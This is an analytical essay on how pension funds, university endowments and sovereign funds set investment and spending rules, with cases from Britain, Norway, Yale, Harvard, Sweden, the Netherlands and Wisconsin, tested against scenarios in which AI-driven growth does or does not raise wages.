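If every pension fund moves from shares into bonds, companies may find it harder to raise money for risky projects. Matt, an economist at the London School of Economics, tested this using Britain's Pensions Act 2004, which followed the collapse of a large company scheme. Under the Act, the regulator compared each scheme's assets at market prices with its promises, discounted at the yield on inflation-linked gilts, and could intervene if the ratio fell too low. Holding shares now made that ratio volatile. By mid-2007 pension funds had sold £65 billion of shares and moved into gilts and long-dated swaps. Life insurers, which also owe money decades ahead, did not sell, so Matt attributes the move to the rules.

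No usable record existed of which schemes had owned which companies, so Matt built one from 122 freedom-of-information requests covering the 98 council-run schemes. Schemes that were more underfunded in 2002 later sold more of their shares. For each company, Matt multiplied each scheme's 2002 stake by the percentage by which that scheme later cut its shareholdings, then added up the results. This let him compare companies that happened to have heavy sellers among their owners with similar companies that did not.

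For each percentage point of a company's shares that pension funds gave up, its share price was about 0.5% lower after a year, and other investors did not make up the difference. Capital spending fell by about 1%. Research and development spending fell more slowly, by 1.2% after five years and about 2% after eight, as one would expect because firms set these budgets years ahead.

The comparison would be unfair if underfunded schemes had picked companies that were going to do worse anyway. Matt shows that the schemes held much the same mix of shares, close to the market index, and differed mainly in the amount they held. He gets similar results when he uses each scheme's ratio of contributors to pensioners to predict the sales.

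Matt uses a model to extend the findings from companies to the whole economy, and the evidence there is weaker. In his model, the sell-off cut British growth by 0.14 percentage points a year, from 2.80% to 2.66%. He puts the loss over twenty years at 5.4% of output, although a gap of 0.14 points compounds to only about 2.7%. Research also takes up 20% of GDP in the model, far more than it really does. In theory, the sell-off could even have raised growth, because established firms that invest less free up skilled workers for newcomers.

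The 2004 Act may not be the only cause of the sales. Pension funds held about 40% of their assets in British shares in 2002 and hold about 6% now. Liz Fernando, a pensions investment executive, told a House of Commons committee that schemes had aged and that investors no longer favoured British companies. Ageing schemes would have moved towards bonds under any rules, and Matt's finding about contributors and pensioners fits her account as well as it fits his.

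Even so, his evidence on research spending is good enough to take seriously. It should matter little to the trustees of a single scheme, whose choices hardly affect the price of capital and whose duty is to pay the pensions. It matters more to a government, because a funding rule that pushes every scheme to sell shares at once could slow the growth that later taxpayers and workers will depend on.

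## The case for owning a share of the whole economy

Pension funds sell shares because shares do not match fixed promises, but a university, or a government saving for future generations, has usually made no such promise. It wants to keep employing professors or running hospitals, and the cost depends on how rich everyone else becomes. No bond's payments follow that cost, so these institutions mostly own shares and other stakes in businesses, and spend part of the return each year.

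AI strengthens the case for owning a share of the whole economy if output grows much faster than wages. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, for example, the extra income goes almost entirely to owners of capital. An institution that owned capital would share in that income, while one that relied on wages, or on taxes and contributions that come out of them, would gain little.

Merton (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for University Endowment Funds*, advises universities to count future gifts and grants as assets when deciding how much capital to own. Suppose a university has an endowment of $400 million and expects gifts worth $200 million, which rise and fall like a half-and-half mix of shares and cash. If it wants 60% of the combined $600 million in shares, it needs $360 million. The gifts already behave like $100 million of shares, so the endowment should hold the other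 $260 million itself.

The same reasoning applies to a government. Its biggest asset is its claim on future taxes, much of which depends on wages. If AI moves income from workers to owners, those taxes would shrink, and a fund that holds shares would help offset the loss. This assumes that the companies whose shares a fund can buy will earn AI's profits, which may instead go to companies that never list on a stock exchange.

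### How Norway and Yale do it

Norway's fund is worth more than 22,000 billion kroner, with about 70% of it in shares. In *The Finance Speech*, Tangen (2026), who runs the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, describes it as invested in "a little in everything, all over the world". The government's guideline is to spend 3% of the fund a year, which is the return it assumes the fund will earn after inflation, but it can spend more for a while in a crisis. Withdrawals pay for a quarter of the national budget.

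Yale became known for a different approach, often called the endowment model. A university that never has to sell in a hurry can buy things that are hard to sell, such as stakes in private companies, and expect a higher return in exchange. Harvard invests in a similar way, and in 2025 it had 41% of its endowment in private equity (including venture capital), 31% in hedge funds and only 14% in listed shares, according to Harvard Management Company's *FY25 HMC Annual Report* (2025).

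Yale's results support the case for owning a share of the whole economy. According to AI-CIO's *Yale Endowment Returns 11.1% in Fiscal 2025, Tempered by Buyouts, Real Estate*, its endowment returned 9.4% a year in the ten years to June 2025 and paid out $15.3 billion, equal to 60% of its value at the start. It still ended the decade much larger than it began.

Yale did worse in the last three of those years, returning 1.8%, 5.6% and 11.1%, which compounds to about 6% a year. Over the same period a University of California fund that tracked stock and bond indexes returned 15% a year, according to Bloomberg's *Yale's Endowment Model Falters at Tough Moment for Universities* (2026). Dimmock, Wang and Yang find in *The Endowment Model and Modern Portfolio Theory* that how much a university should hold in locked-up assets depends on the extra return those assets offer, how far their risk differs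 from that of listed shares, and how much the university minds uneven spending. A university that has to pay salaries through a crash should mind uneven spending a good deal.

### How much a fund can spend for ever

The economist James Tobin framed this debate in 1974, when he called trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He wanted them to find the spending rate an institution could sustain indefinitely, so that later students would get as much from the endowment as current ones.

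If shares earn an average of 5% a year after inflation, a fund that spends 5% a year will almost certainly not keep its value. *Portfolio Choice with Sustainable Spending* (Campbell and Sigalov, 2020) explains why. Suppose a fund gains 21% one year and loses 11% the next. Its average return is 5%, but 100 has become 107.7, which is growth of only 3.8% a year. An equal percentage gain doesn't make up for a loss, because it starts from a smaller sum.

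The long-run limit on spending is therefore the compound return, which is roughly the average return minus half the variance (the square of the volatility). With an average return of 5% and volatility of 16%, this is

0.05 − ½ × 0.16² = 0.037, or 3.7% a year.

If the average is the same but volatility is 25%, it is 1.9%. A fund that still spends 5% a year would typically have 53% of its purchasing power left after fifty years in the first case and 21% in the second. Elm Wealth (2021) ran a similar calculation for a policy of spending 5.1% a year, close to Yale's target of 5.25%, and found that the median payment fell by about 40% over fifty years and by two thirds over a hundred.

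The average value of such a fund never falls, because a few extremely lucky outcomes raise the average. *Using Asset Allocation to Protect Spending* (Dybvig, 1998) compares this to betting the whole endowment on a horse race at fair odds, which also preserves capital on average.

Trustees who hope for an AI boom could easily spend too much. Suppose they expect shares to return 4% a year but see a one-in-ten chance of 15%. Their average expected return is 5.1%. If they spend 5.1% a year, there is a 90% chance that they will spend more than their shares return.

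Campbell and Martin, in *Sustainability in a Risky World*, reach a different spending limit by requiring that no generation expect to be worse off than the one before it. Later generations face a wider range of outcomes, so they need more money on average to make up for the risk. In the simplest version of the model, the sustainable spending rate is halfway between the safe interest rate and the expected return on a well-chosen portfolio. With a safe rate of 1.5% and an expected return of 5%, that is 3.25%.

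Norway lowered the spending rate for its oil fund from 4% to 3% in 2017, which looks prudent by this standard. But if the fund's average return is 3%, with a standard deviation of, say, 12% a year, its compound return is only about 2.3%, less than the roughly 2.6% of the fund that this year's budget spends.

A rule that ties spending to the expected return also encourages risk. When safe interest rates fall, the fund can keep up its payout only by buying more shares. Campbell and Sigalov derive a formula for a fund that spends its average return. With their illustrative parameter values, the fund puts 45% in shares when the safe real rate is 5%, 54% at 2%, and 62% at zero. Safe rates would probably be low in a long stagnation, which would push endowments with this rule into more shares just when shares might earn little.

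### A percentage of the fund or a fixed sum

A fund that pays out a percentage of its value cannot run out of money, but its payments can collapse. Paying a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum instead keeps beneficiaries' income steady until the money runs out.

Suppose a fund worth 100 pays out 4, loses half its value in a crash, and then earns 5% a year. If it pays out 4% of its value each year, the payment drops to about 2 and takes 87 years to get back to 4. If it keeps paying 4 a year, it runs out of money in about 19 years.

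The table applies both rules to the four invented paths from the first section, assuming no crash. The fund holds only shares and pays out at the start of each year. The last row shows the cost, after thirty years, of the work that 4 buys today, if the whole cost is wages.

| | Stagnation | Ordinary | Fast and shared | Fast, flat wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on shares a year | −1% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
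| Payment after 30 years, 4% of value | 0.9 | 5.1 | 78 | 78 |
| Payment after 30 years, fixed sum | 0 (runs out in year 23) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of the same work | 4 | 6.3 | 265 | 4 |

Both rules do badly in stagnation. The fixed sum empties the fund, and the percentage rule cuts the payment by more than three quarters. When growth is fast and shared, the fixed sum buys almost nothing, even though the fund has grown to more than 4,600 and could pay out far more.

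Most universities try to smooth the payouts that a percentage rule would give. AGB's *Endowment Spending Policy* reports that 74% of American institutions in a 2021 study based their payout on a moving average of the endowment's value. *Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm* (Mork, Harang and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, named after MIT and Tobin. It often sets this year's payment at 80% of last year's plus 20% of what a plain percentage rule would give.

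If a fund that pays 5% loses 40% of its value, the MIT–Tobin method cuts the first payment by 8%, while a plain percentage rule would cut it by 40%. But the fund then pays out 7.7% of what it has left, and it sells assets when prices are low. Dybvig warns that if the market keeps falling, smoothing can erode an endowment badly enough to cause a deeper cut later. In *Evaluating Spending Policies in a Low-Return Environment*, Wang, Chapman and colleagues (2018) studied a rule that keeps payments on a steady path unless they fall below 3% or rise above 7% of the fund, and found that it can make short-run cuts much less likely.

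Dybvig proposes that spending should never fall. The fund holds enough safe assets to pay for current spending for ever, and invests the rest in shares. It raises spending only when the shares have done well enough to pay for the increase permanently. With a safe real return of 3%, for example, a fund of 100 could start by spending 1.5 a year, with 50 in safe assets and 50 in shares.

This protects the beneficiaries from stagnation and still gives them part of a boom, but their payments start at about a third of what a normal endowment pays. If the safe return is only 1.5%, guaranteeing even that much requires keeping the whole fund in safe assets. Mork and colleagues make the same calculation for Norway's fund, which was worth about $1.3 trillion in 2022 and gave the government $30 billion that year. To guarantee that sum for ever at a safe real return of 2.5%, Norway would have had to sell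 almost all its shares.

Mork and colleagues consider a compromise in which the government strongly dislikes spending less than voters expect but can tolerate it occasionally. They find that the government should spend much less than the fund's expected return, and that after a loss it should usually cut spending by a larger percentage than the fund has fallen, which few finance ministers would want to do.

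### When costs rise with wages

The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, though the players expect modern wages. Work that stays labour-intensive gets more expensive as productivity rises elsewhere. Universities have this problem. American college costs rose faster than consumer prices in nine of the past eleven years, according to *Keeping the Lights On* by Novello (2026), of the research arm of the investment firm Commonfund.

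To keep up with such costs, a fund can spend only about the difference between its return and wage growth. On the ordinary path, a return of 5% and wage growth of 1.5% leave 3.5% to spend, so a payout of 4% slowly falls behind. When growth is fast and shared, the return and wage growth are both 15%, which leaves nothing to spend. A fund that keeps paying out 4% covers only 29% of the original work after thirty years, even though its payments have risen nineteenfold.

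Capital as a whole can keep pace with the economy while individual owners fall behind, because much of the new capital comes from new saving, and a fund that spends its income adds none. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the return on capital is only about half the growth rate of output, so a fund would grow more slowly than GDP even if it spent nothing, though still much faster than wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, the return is more than double the growth rate, so a fund could spend around a fifth of its value each year and still keep pace with GDP.

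Shares are therefore an excellent hedge against a boom that leaves workers no better off, but a much weaker one if wages rise too. If wages were high elsewhere, a university could avoid some of the rising wage costs by using machines for part of its teaching and research, but that would not be the kind of work its donors paid for.

Merton suggests choosing assets that rise in value when the university's own costs do, such as housing near campus, because a university has to pay its staff enough to live there. He also imagines a biology institute that receives gifts from biotech entrepreneurs. Those gifts depend on how biotech companies do, so the institute should own fewer biotech shares. But if the same companies are bidding up the pay of its best scientists, it may need some of their shares to cover the cost. A computer science department that loses staff to AI companies is in the same position.

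### What the endowment has to pay for

*Economic Budgeting for Endowment-Dependent Universities* (Campbell, Stein and Wu, 2024) tests whether a rich university can afford its plans, using Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which gets about half its income from the endowment. By ordinary accounting, the faculty had a surplus of $63 million in 2023. But this method counts withdrawals from the endowment as income, so a university can always balance its budget by withdrawing more.

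The paper instead adds up all the faculty's future costs and income, including building work, and discounts them at 5% after inflation. Costs exceed income by $28.4 billion. The faculty's share of the endowment, less its debt and with future gifts added, is worth $21.9 billion. The remaining $6.5 billion gap is equivalent to a deficit of $327 million a year, about a fifth of what the faculty spends.

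If the endowment earns 4% instead of 5%, the deficit becomes $526 million. This larger deficit is probably the better estimate, because the assumed returns, which average 5% with 15% volatility, compound to about 3.9%. A single year with a 10% loss after inflation would raise the original deficit to $461 million.

Pay growth affects the deficit almost as much as returns do. The baseline projection has pay costs growing 1% a year. If they grew half a point more slowly from 2028, the deficit would shrink by $112 million, and if they grew half a point faster, it would widen by at least as much. If AI raised wages by several percent a year without raising returns, this faculty would be in serious financial trouble.

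They also defend discounting at the expected return, a practice criticised in the previous section when pension plans use it. A pension plan owes fixed sums, whereas a university can cut its plans when returns disappoint. The defence depends on the university being able to make those cuts, and they conclude that an endowment should take no more risk than this flexibility allows. Tenured professors and half-finished laboratories make quick changes hard. Donors have also restricted more than 80% of Harvard's endowed funds to particular purposes, according to Harvard University's *FY25 Financial Report*.

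Hoxby (2012), in *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*, objects to any percentage rule. She compares a university to a venture capitalist that invests in students and research, and argues that its spending should depend on how good its current opportunities are, which a rule such as 4.5% of the endowment's three-year average value ignores. She also endorses much of a 1990 review by Henry Hansmann, who found Tobin's appeal to fairness between generations unpersuasive. Hansmann thought there were better reasons to have an endowment, namely that it cushions the university in hard times and protects its independence.

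Hansmann's point is a problem for funds that hold mostly shares, because a cushion is most useful in a slump, when those funds have lost value and their spending rules call for a cut. The weakness of Hoxby's approach is that trustees under pressure can always find a good opportunity. Fixed rules restrain them only somewhat. Brown and Tiu (2013), in *The Interaction of Spending Policies, Asset Allocation Strategies, and Investment Performance*, found that about a quarter of endowments changed their spending rules in any given year.

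### Budgets built on boom values

Norway's fund has more than doubled in value in four years. In 2010 its managers expected shares to return 7% a year. Over the next fifteen years shares returned 11% a year in dollars and 14% in kroner, and the fund earned almost 9,000 billion kroner from them instead of the 3,000 billion expected. Tangen calls this "largely luck".

In his speech he also calculated the effect of the fund's shares losing 80% of their value, as in the Great Depression. He suggested that an AI bubble bursting during a trade war could cause such a crash. The fund would lose more than 12,000 billion kroner, and the 3% rule would then allow spending of about 290 billion a year, compared with 579 billion in this year's budget. The difference equals Norway's defence budget plus the running costs of all its hospitals.

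The government could choose not to make the cut, since the rule allows it to spend more in a crisis. But if it kept withdrawing 579 billion a year through a decade in which the fund earned nothing, the fund would shrink to about 3,900 billion, and 3% of that is only 117 billion. Tangen's worst case would return the fund to roughly its size in 2019. Norway managed with that then, but its budget has grown since.

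Several American university endowments made large gains in the year to June 2026. Harvard's returned 27.1%, Stanford's 31.7%, Yale's 26.3% and Princeton's 23.7%, according to Universal Asset Owners' *Largest University Endowments 2026* (2026), which collects results from universities and the press. MIT's returned 10.3%. The endowments with the highest returns owned stakes in AI companies or in SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI and listed on the stock market during the year. Washington University in St. Louis returned 37.3%, helped by a SpaceX investment that returned 3,000%.

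Those results support the endowment model, because a fund that held only listed shares would have missed much of the gain. They also show that the model is far from owning the whole economy, since two universities with the same proportion in private companies could get very different returns if only one had bought SpaceX.

Endowment spending was already rising before the boom. A study of 657 American institutions found that withdrawals rose 11% in the year to June 2025, the sharpest increase since 2010, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are universities running down their endowments?* Endowments paid for 15.2% of operating costs, up from 10.9% in 2023, as federal funding fell and costs rose. A few heavily dependent institutions pull up that average, and the median is 6.1%, according to Novello.

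Because universities smooth their endowment payouts, most of the 2026 gains have yet to reach their budgets. Yale says that even its return for the year to June 2025 only began to affect its budget in July 2026. It paid out $2.2 billion in the latest year. If it still aims to spend 5.25% a year, its $54.5 billion endowment would eventually pay out about $2.9 billion. A professor hired with the extra money could expect a salary for thirty years, but a loss like the 24.6% Yale suffered in fiscal 2009 would take the payout back to about $2.2 billion.

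Governments may also want a share of the gains. In 2025 Congress raised the top tax rate on endowment returns from 1.4% to 8%, which Harvard expects to cost it about $300 million a year, according to The Harvard Crimson (2025). If AI made endowments many times richer while wages did not rise, voters would probably ask for higher taxes on them.

Princeton has been more cautious than most. In February 2026 it lowered the long-term return it uses for planning from 10.2% to 8%, and it kept the lower figure after a year in which it earned 23.7%. American endowments have earned an average of 6.2% a year since the start of the century.

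## The case for promises that adjust

In the invented example, no mix of bonds and shares could pay the wage-linked promise in full on all four paths. A trustee who has made such a promise can either hope to avoid the paths where it can't be paid in full, or write into it how it will change on those paths. Without such a rule, a promise that no portfolio can keep tends to be broken late, in a crisis, at the expense of whoever has the least say at the time. A rule set in advance settles who will lose before anyone knows whether they will be among the losers.

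Indexation is already a rule of this kind. Countries have long linked pensions to prices or wages, and some have recently added links to demography or to the pension system's own finances (slides by Diamond (2020), in *Designing DB plans*). Unlike a price index, the newer indexes can lower a pension when money runs short.

### Trading with people who are not born yet

Ball and Mankiw (2007) argue in *Intergenerational Risk Sharing in the Spirit of Arrow, Debreu, and Rawls* that such rules can do more than ration losses. A saver who fears a crash can sell shares to someone alive at the time, but not to someone who will be born in thirty years, so each generation carries the whole risk of the returns it lives through. Ball and Mankiw ask what bargain all generations would strike if they could meet before any of them was born, knowing when they would live but not whether they would be lucky.

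In their model, everyone lives for two periods, saving one unit when young and spending the proceeds when old. The savings grow to m on average, but in any period they come out either j above or j below that. If savings double on average over a working life, so that m is 2, and j is 0.2, a generation that gets the bad return ends up with 1.8, and the next generation starts afresh.

Under the bargain, the young give 0.1 of their unit to the unlucky old, who now have 1.9. The young invest the remaining 0.9, which doubles to 1.8. When they are old, the next generation gives them 0.1, so they also have 1.9, as does every later generation. Each generation loses 0.1, instead of one generation losing 0.2. Good returns are shared in the same way. In general, each generation bears a fraction (m−1)/m of every shock, as long as the shocks are small. Because a large loss hurts more than twice as much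 as one half its size, every generation expects to be better off than without the bargain.

The loss is permanent, though. A second bad return takes everybody down to 1.8 and a third to 1.7, so pensions rise and fall with no normal level to return to. An institution that shares losses this way can't promise that a pension cut will be temporary. Generations can share losses with future ones only because the young invest less after a bad return. In a variant of the model where nobody can invest, generations can share losses only with others alive at the same time.

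The unborn cannot sign such a contract, so the state has to enforce it. One way is for the pension system to collect the savings, hold shares, and pay the benefit it could sustain for ever if there were no more shocks. In the example, that benefit drops from 2 to 1.9 after the bad return. The other way is for the system to hold safe bonds while households hold the shares. The system must then pay an extra 0.1 to a household whose shares have lost 0.2, and 0.1 less to one whose shares have gained 0.2. Economists call this negative indexation, because benefits move in the opposite direction to share returns. With individual retirement accounts, each generation bears its own gains and losses instead of sharing them with other generations.

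Negative indexation works in the model because every retiree owns the same amount of shares, but many real retirees own almost none. If AI made share prices rise sharply while wages stagnated, a negatively indexed pension would fall even for people who had gained nothing from the rise. A pension system that holds the shares itself avoids this, and it seems much better if AI might enrich shareholders but not workers.

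### Are future workers good bearers of today's losses?

Pension funds with compulsory membership have used this theory to justify holding more shares. *Optimal risk-sharing in pension funds when stock and labor markets are co-integrated* (Boelaars and Mehlkopf, 2019) starts from a model by Christian Gollier in which a fund counts future members' contributions as part of its wealth. In this model, if the safe return is 2% and shares are expected to return 3.9 percentage points more, the fund holds about 58% more in shares than its members would choose if they saved separately. It also spreads gains and losses over time, so a crash barely affects current pensions.

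Gollier's model treats future wages as safe. Boelaars and Mehlkopf replace this assumption with one from earlier American research, in which wages and dividends drift apart in the short run but come back together over the years. A crash today then predicts lower wages for tomorrow's workers, who would lose again if the fund also asked them to cover today's pension losses.

This reverses the advice, so the fund should hold fewer shares than its members would choose alone, and pensions should swing by more than the fund's own finances, which moves risk from future generations to current ones. Boelaars and Mehlkopf find that this holds across the wide range of estimates they consider. American data since 1929 imply that about a fifth of any gap between wages and dividends closes each year. Data since the Second World War imply about a twentieth, which would leave about half the gap after fourteen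 years. They accept that nobody can measure this reliably and conclude that a planner who guards against the worst case would not push risk onto future generations.

The objection is strong for ordinary recessions and long stagnation, when wages and shares perform poorly together. But it assumes that labour's share of income is stable, and several of the AI models in the first section drop that assumption. If share returns soar while wages stall, future workers do badly just when the fund does well. Shares would then insure those workers against automation, and the workers should receive most of the fund's gains, ahead of people who have already retired.

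A fall in share prices is harder to deal with. If shares fall because AI automates less work than investors expected, wages may hold up, and future workers could reasonably bear part of the loss. If the fall marks the start of stagnation, they can't. The fund's losses might be the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the funding ratio will sometimes make the wrong people bear them. A better rule would also take wages into account. Ball and Mankiw reach a similar result when they make wages uncertain in their model, because the old then share wage risk as well as investment risk.

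### Sweden's brake

Sweden has used an automatic rule for long enough to show how one works in practice. Workers pay 16% of their earnings into the income pension and 2.5% into invested accounts, according to the Swedish government's *The Swedish pension system in brief* (2026). The 16% pays for current pensions, but the state also records it in an account in the worker's name. Barr and Diamond (2011), in *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism*, explain that this account earns interest equal to the growth of average earnings. At retirement, the state turns it into a yearly pension based on life expectancy. The pension then rises each year by wage growth minus 1.6 percentage points. If real wages grow by 1.6%, as the designers assumed, the pension keeps pace with prices.

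Settergren (2021), head of analysis at the Swedish Pensions Agency, calls the next step the system's "final" stabiliser. Each year the agency calculates

balance ratio = (contribution assets + buffer fund) / pension liabilities

The contribution assets are one year's contributions multiplied by the average time a krona spends in the system. That time is about 31 years, because a typical krona comes in from a 45-year-old and goes out to a 76-year-old. The buffer fund holds investments to cover gaps between contributions and pensions. At the end of 2025 the contribution assets were 11,370 billion kronor, the buffer fund 2,234 billion and the liabilities 11,859 billion, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange rapport 2025* (2026). The ratio of assets to liabilities was therefore 1.1472.

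If the ratio falls below 1, a brake comes on. Instead of growing at the rate of wages, w, accounts grow at

(1 + w) × balance ratio − 1

If wages rise 3% and the ratio is 0.97, workers' accounts change by 1.03 × 0.97 − 1, or about −0.1%, instead of growing by 3%. Pensions already in payment also lose the usual 1.6 points, so they fall by about 1.7%. Once the ratio rises above 1 again, accounts and pensions grow faster than wages until they have caught up.

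The financial crisis triggered the brake. The buffer fund shrank from 898 billion kronor to 707 billion in 2008, and the ratio fell to 0.9672, according to the Center for Retirement Research (2009) at Boston College. Slow wage growth alone would have cut pensions by 1.3% in 2010, and the brake would have made the cut 4.6%. Before that cut took effect, the government changed the calculation to use a three-year average of the buffer fund's value, so that the crash counted only gradually.

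That postponed much of the loss. The 2011 ratio was 0.9549, which lowered indexation by 4.5%, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2009*. Pensions fell in both years and became an issue in the 2010 election campaign, according to the agency's *Orange Report 2010* (2011).

### Who loses when the brake comes on

Barr and Diamond objected more to the distribution of the losses than to their size. In their example, wages grow at 5% a year, and the brake cuts the growth of accounts to 4% for two years, after which they catch up at 6% for two. A worker who starts with 1,000 kronor and adds 100 a year ends with 1,672, compared with 1,668 without the brake. The worker gains because the 6% also applies to money paid in while the brake was on. A pensioner gets smaller payments for three years before they return to their original path, and never recovers the missing money.

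The brake can also hurt low earners more than high earners. A cut in the interest on accounts most affects people who earned a large share of their money early in their careers. Lower earners typically earn a larger share early because their pay rises less over time.

Barr and Diamond proposed to apply the ratio to only a fifth of the wage growth that pensions follow. With inflation at 2%, real wage growth at 1.6% and a ratio of 0.97, a pension would then lose 0.6% of its purchasing power in a year, compared with 3% under the original rule. The system would take longer to recover, so more generations would share the cost. They also liked the suggestion by the economists Alan Auerbach and Ronald Lee that the system respond to only a fraction of any fall in the ratio. Sweden now calculates a similar damped ratio, which moves a third as far from 1 as the full one. A ratio of 0.97 becomes 0.99,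 and with wages up 3%, pensions would rise by 0.4% instead of falling by 1.7%, as they once would have.

Diamond's working paper *Pensions and Turbulence* (2026) returns to automatic adjustment, risk and fairness. Economists disagree about how to share risk fairly between workers and pensioners. Barr and Diamond want workers to bear more of it because they can work longer or save more, while a retired person of 85 can do neither. Boelaars and Mehlkopf cite Henning Bohn's argument that workers already bear the risk to their wages, so an efficient system would move risk from them to pensioners, unless people become much more averse to risk as they age. Most people probably do become much more averse to risk, if only because they have fewer ways to make up a loss, so Barr and Diamond's position seems sounder for people well into retirement.

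### When the ratio is too high

A rule that can adjust pensions down but not up has its own problem. *Applying the Swedish Pension Brake* (Lassila and Valkonen, 2008) simulated the Swedish rule in Finland's pension system and found that, depending on the contribution rate, it either slowly depleted the system or built up huge funds, although these problems might take a very long time to appear. Scaling the rule properly fixed both.

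Under a Swedish law in force since August 2026, a ratio above 1.15 creates a surplus, and the system pays out a third of it over three years and keeps the rest, according to the trade publication IPE. The first payments could come in 2027, but the ratio for that year, 1.1472, is just below the threshold.

We can use the 2025 accounts to estimate how this would work if AI made output soar while wages stayed flat. With flat wages and a constant workforce, contributions and liabilities would hardly change in real terms. If the buffer fund earned 15% a year, it would double in five years and the ratio would reach about 1.34. Sharing out a third of the excess over 1.15 would raise pensions by about 6%. But pensions follow wage growth minus 1.6 points a year, so they would already have lost about 8% of their purchasing power, more than the surplus rule would restore.

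In stagnation, the brake would probably stay off for years. The buffer fund could lose more than three quarters of its value before the ratio fell to 1. Flat wages slow the growth of both assets and liabilities, so they barely change the ratio. A shrinking workforce is more dangerous, because a 15% fall in contributions would use up the whole surplus. The Swedish Pensions Agency says its method assumes a constant workforce and may overstate assets slightly if the population falls. Mass unemployment caused by automation would also cut contributions, though less than one might expect, since unemployed people keep earning pension rights.

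The ratio stays above 1 in all three scenarios of the agency's own 75-year projections, according to European Pensions' *75-year projections confirm long-term financial stability of Swedish income pension system*. This is good evidence that the system will stay solvent through ordinary ageing, but weak evidence that pensions will be adequate, because the formula can keep the ratio above 1 while pensions lose purchasing power every year.

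### The Dutch switch and Wisconsin's floor

Sweden's income pension holds few assets compared with what it owes, while the Netherlands is applying adjustable promises to one of the largest pools of funded pensions in the world. Dutch workplace funds used to promise a set pension and had to withhold increases, or make cuts, when their funding ratio fell too low. Low interest rates after 2008 raised the present value of their promises, so many funds increased pensions little or not at all for inflation for over a decade, even though their shares were doing well.

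A law that took effect in 2023 gives Dutch pension funds until January 2028 to move to a system in which contributions are fixed and pensions can rise or fall. In one of the two main versions, a fund still invests everyone's money together but credits each member with a personal portion. Younger members take more of the gains and losses on stocks, and older members get more protection against changes in interest rates. A common reserve, limited to 15% of the fund's assets, can soften cuts. PFZW, the fund for health and care workers and one of the country's largest, moved to the new system on 1 January 2026.

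The Dutch have therefore given up most of the risk sharing with future generations that Ball and Mankiw recommend, which is roughly what Boelaars and Mehlkopf's argument supports. Such a fund cannot become insolvent in the old sense, because it owes its members only what it has. Whether the pension is adequate depends on how much risk each member carries and what happens to the shares.

Wisconsin's plan for public employees takes a middle course. It pays a pension set by a formula and assumes that the money behind it will earn 5% a year. The plan spreads investment gains and losses over five years. Pensions rise when the smoothed return is above 5%, and when it is below, the plan takes back earlier increases but never cuts a pension below its starting amount. After the 2008 crash it made cuts five years in a row, totaling about a fifth for people who had enough past increases to lose and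 nothing for people who had only just retired.

The floor is set in dollars, so inflation reduces its real value. In a long stagnation, cuts would cancel retirees' past increases until benefits reached the floor, and workers and their employers would then have to pay higher contributions. In a boom with flat wages, the rule would pass much of the gain from shares to people already retired, while younger members' pensions would still be based on their stagnant salaries.

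### A fund that tops up the basic pension

A pay-as-you-go system can also let the basic pension rise and fall with contributions and use a fund to add to it. Alonso-Garcia, Hillairet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal investment and Pension policy in Pay-As-You-Go systems under forward utility*, work out how a planner should do this. In the paper, workers contribute 15% of their wages, which pays for a basic pension of 50% of the average wage, falling to 30% once the population has aged.

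The buffer fund starts with one year's contributions and at first adds 5% to the basic pension. Later top-ups are proportional to what is left in the fund, so a larger starting fund pays larger top-ups but doesn't last longer. In 10,000 simulations, the fund lasted 28 years on average with a stable population and 23 years with an ageing one. After twenty years, more than 80% of the funds still had money with a stable population, compared with 64% with an ageing one.

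Pensioners still get the basic pension after the fund runs out, so the system never defaults. The planner also tries to preserve the fund when wages are lower than expected, so if the fund does run out, wages, and with them the basic pension, tend to have done comparatively well.

The simulations assume that wages grow by 2% a year on average and that wage fluctuations are unrelated to the share market, so they do not test the paths that AI might bring. For a rough test of those paths, suppose the fund holds only shares and pays out 5% of its value each year. In stagnation, with shares losing 1% a year, the top-up shrinks from 5% of the basic pension to about 1.5% after twenty years. In a boom with flat wages, it grows to 29%. In that boom, a fund as large as Sweden's, which holds about six years' contributions, would nearly triple the basic pension over the same period. The fund's size does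 not affect how long the model's top-ups last, but it greatly affects how well pensioners do if income moves from workers to owners.

### The rules on the four paths

The table shows how a pension of 100 changes over twenty years of retirement on the four invented paths, in today's purchasing power. The second row uses Sweden's formula without the brake or surplus payments. In the next two rows, the pension follows the value of the retiree's own investments, starting at the level that a steady real return of 1.5% would support. The money outside shares earns 1.5%.

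| Pension after 20 years | Stagnation | Ordinary | Fast and shared | Fast, flat wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-linked, matched with bonds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wage growth minus 1.6 points | 73 | 98 | 1,191 | 73 |
| Follows investments, 30% in shares | 86 | 123 | 219 | 219 |
| Follows investments, all in shares | 61 | 197 | 1,215 | 1,215 |
| Average wage, starting at 100 | 100 | 135 | 1,637 | 100 |

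No institution in the table defaults. Adjustment replaces the risk of insolvency with the risk that the pension is too small, and the retiree bears that risk. The wage rule does very well when growth reaches wages, but on the path with flat wages it cuts the pension by 27% even though the economy becomes sixteen times as large. A pension invested wholly in shares is the opposite of a safe income, since it loses 39% in stagnation, when the retiree's children are no richer and may be unable to help.

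The two rules fail on different paths, so combining them makes sense. A retiree with 70% in bonds and 30% in shares loses 14% in stagnation, which is unpleasant but probably bearable, and gets double the pension in either boom. Adding a wage-linked state pension covers the case where wages and the prices of services run far ahead. But the state pension's formula needs repair, because it subtracts 1.6 points whatever happens to wages, which makes pensioners worse off every year that growth stalls. Linking pensions mostly to prices, with a small part following wages, would remove most of that loss, though workers would pay more in a stagnation.

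### Keeping a rule that hurts

Automatic rules are supposed to spare politicians from voting for cuts, but politicians still have reason to override them when the cuts fall on pensioners, who vote. A Society of Actuaries survey found that most of the countries with such rules in their state pensions adjust by lowering benefits. The United States has the bluntest version. If the Social Security trust funds run out, benefits fall to whatever current income covers, though few people expect Congress to let that happen.

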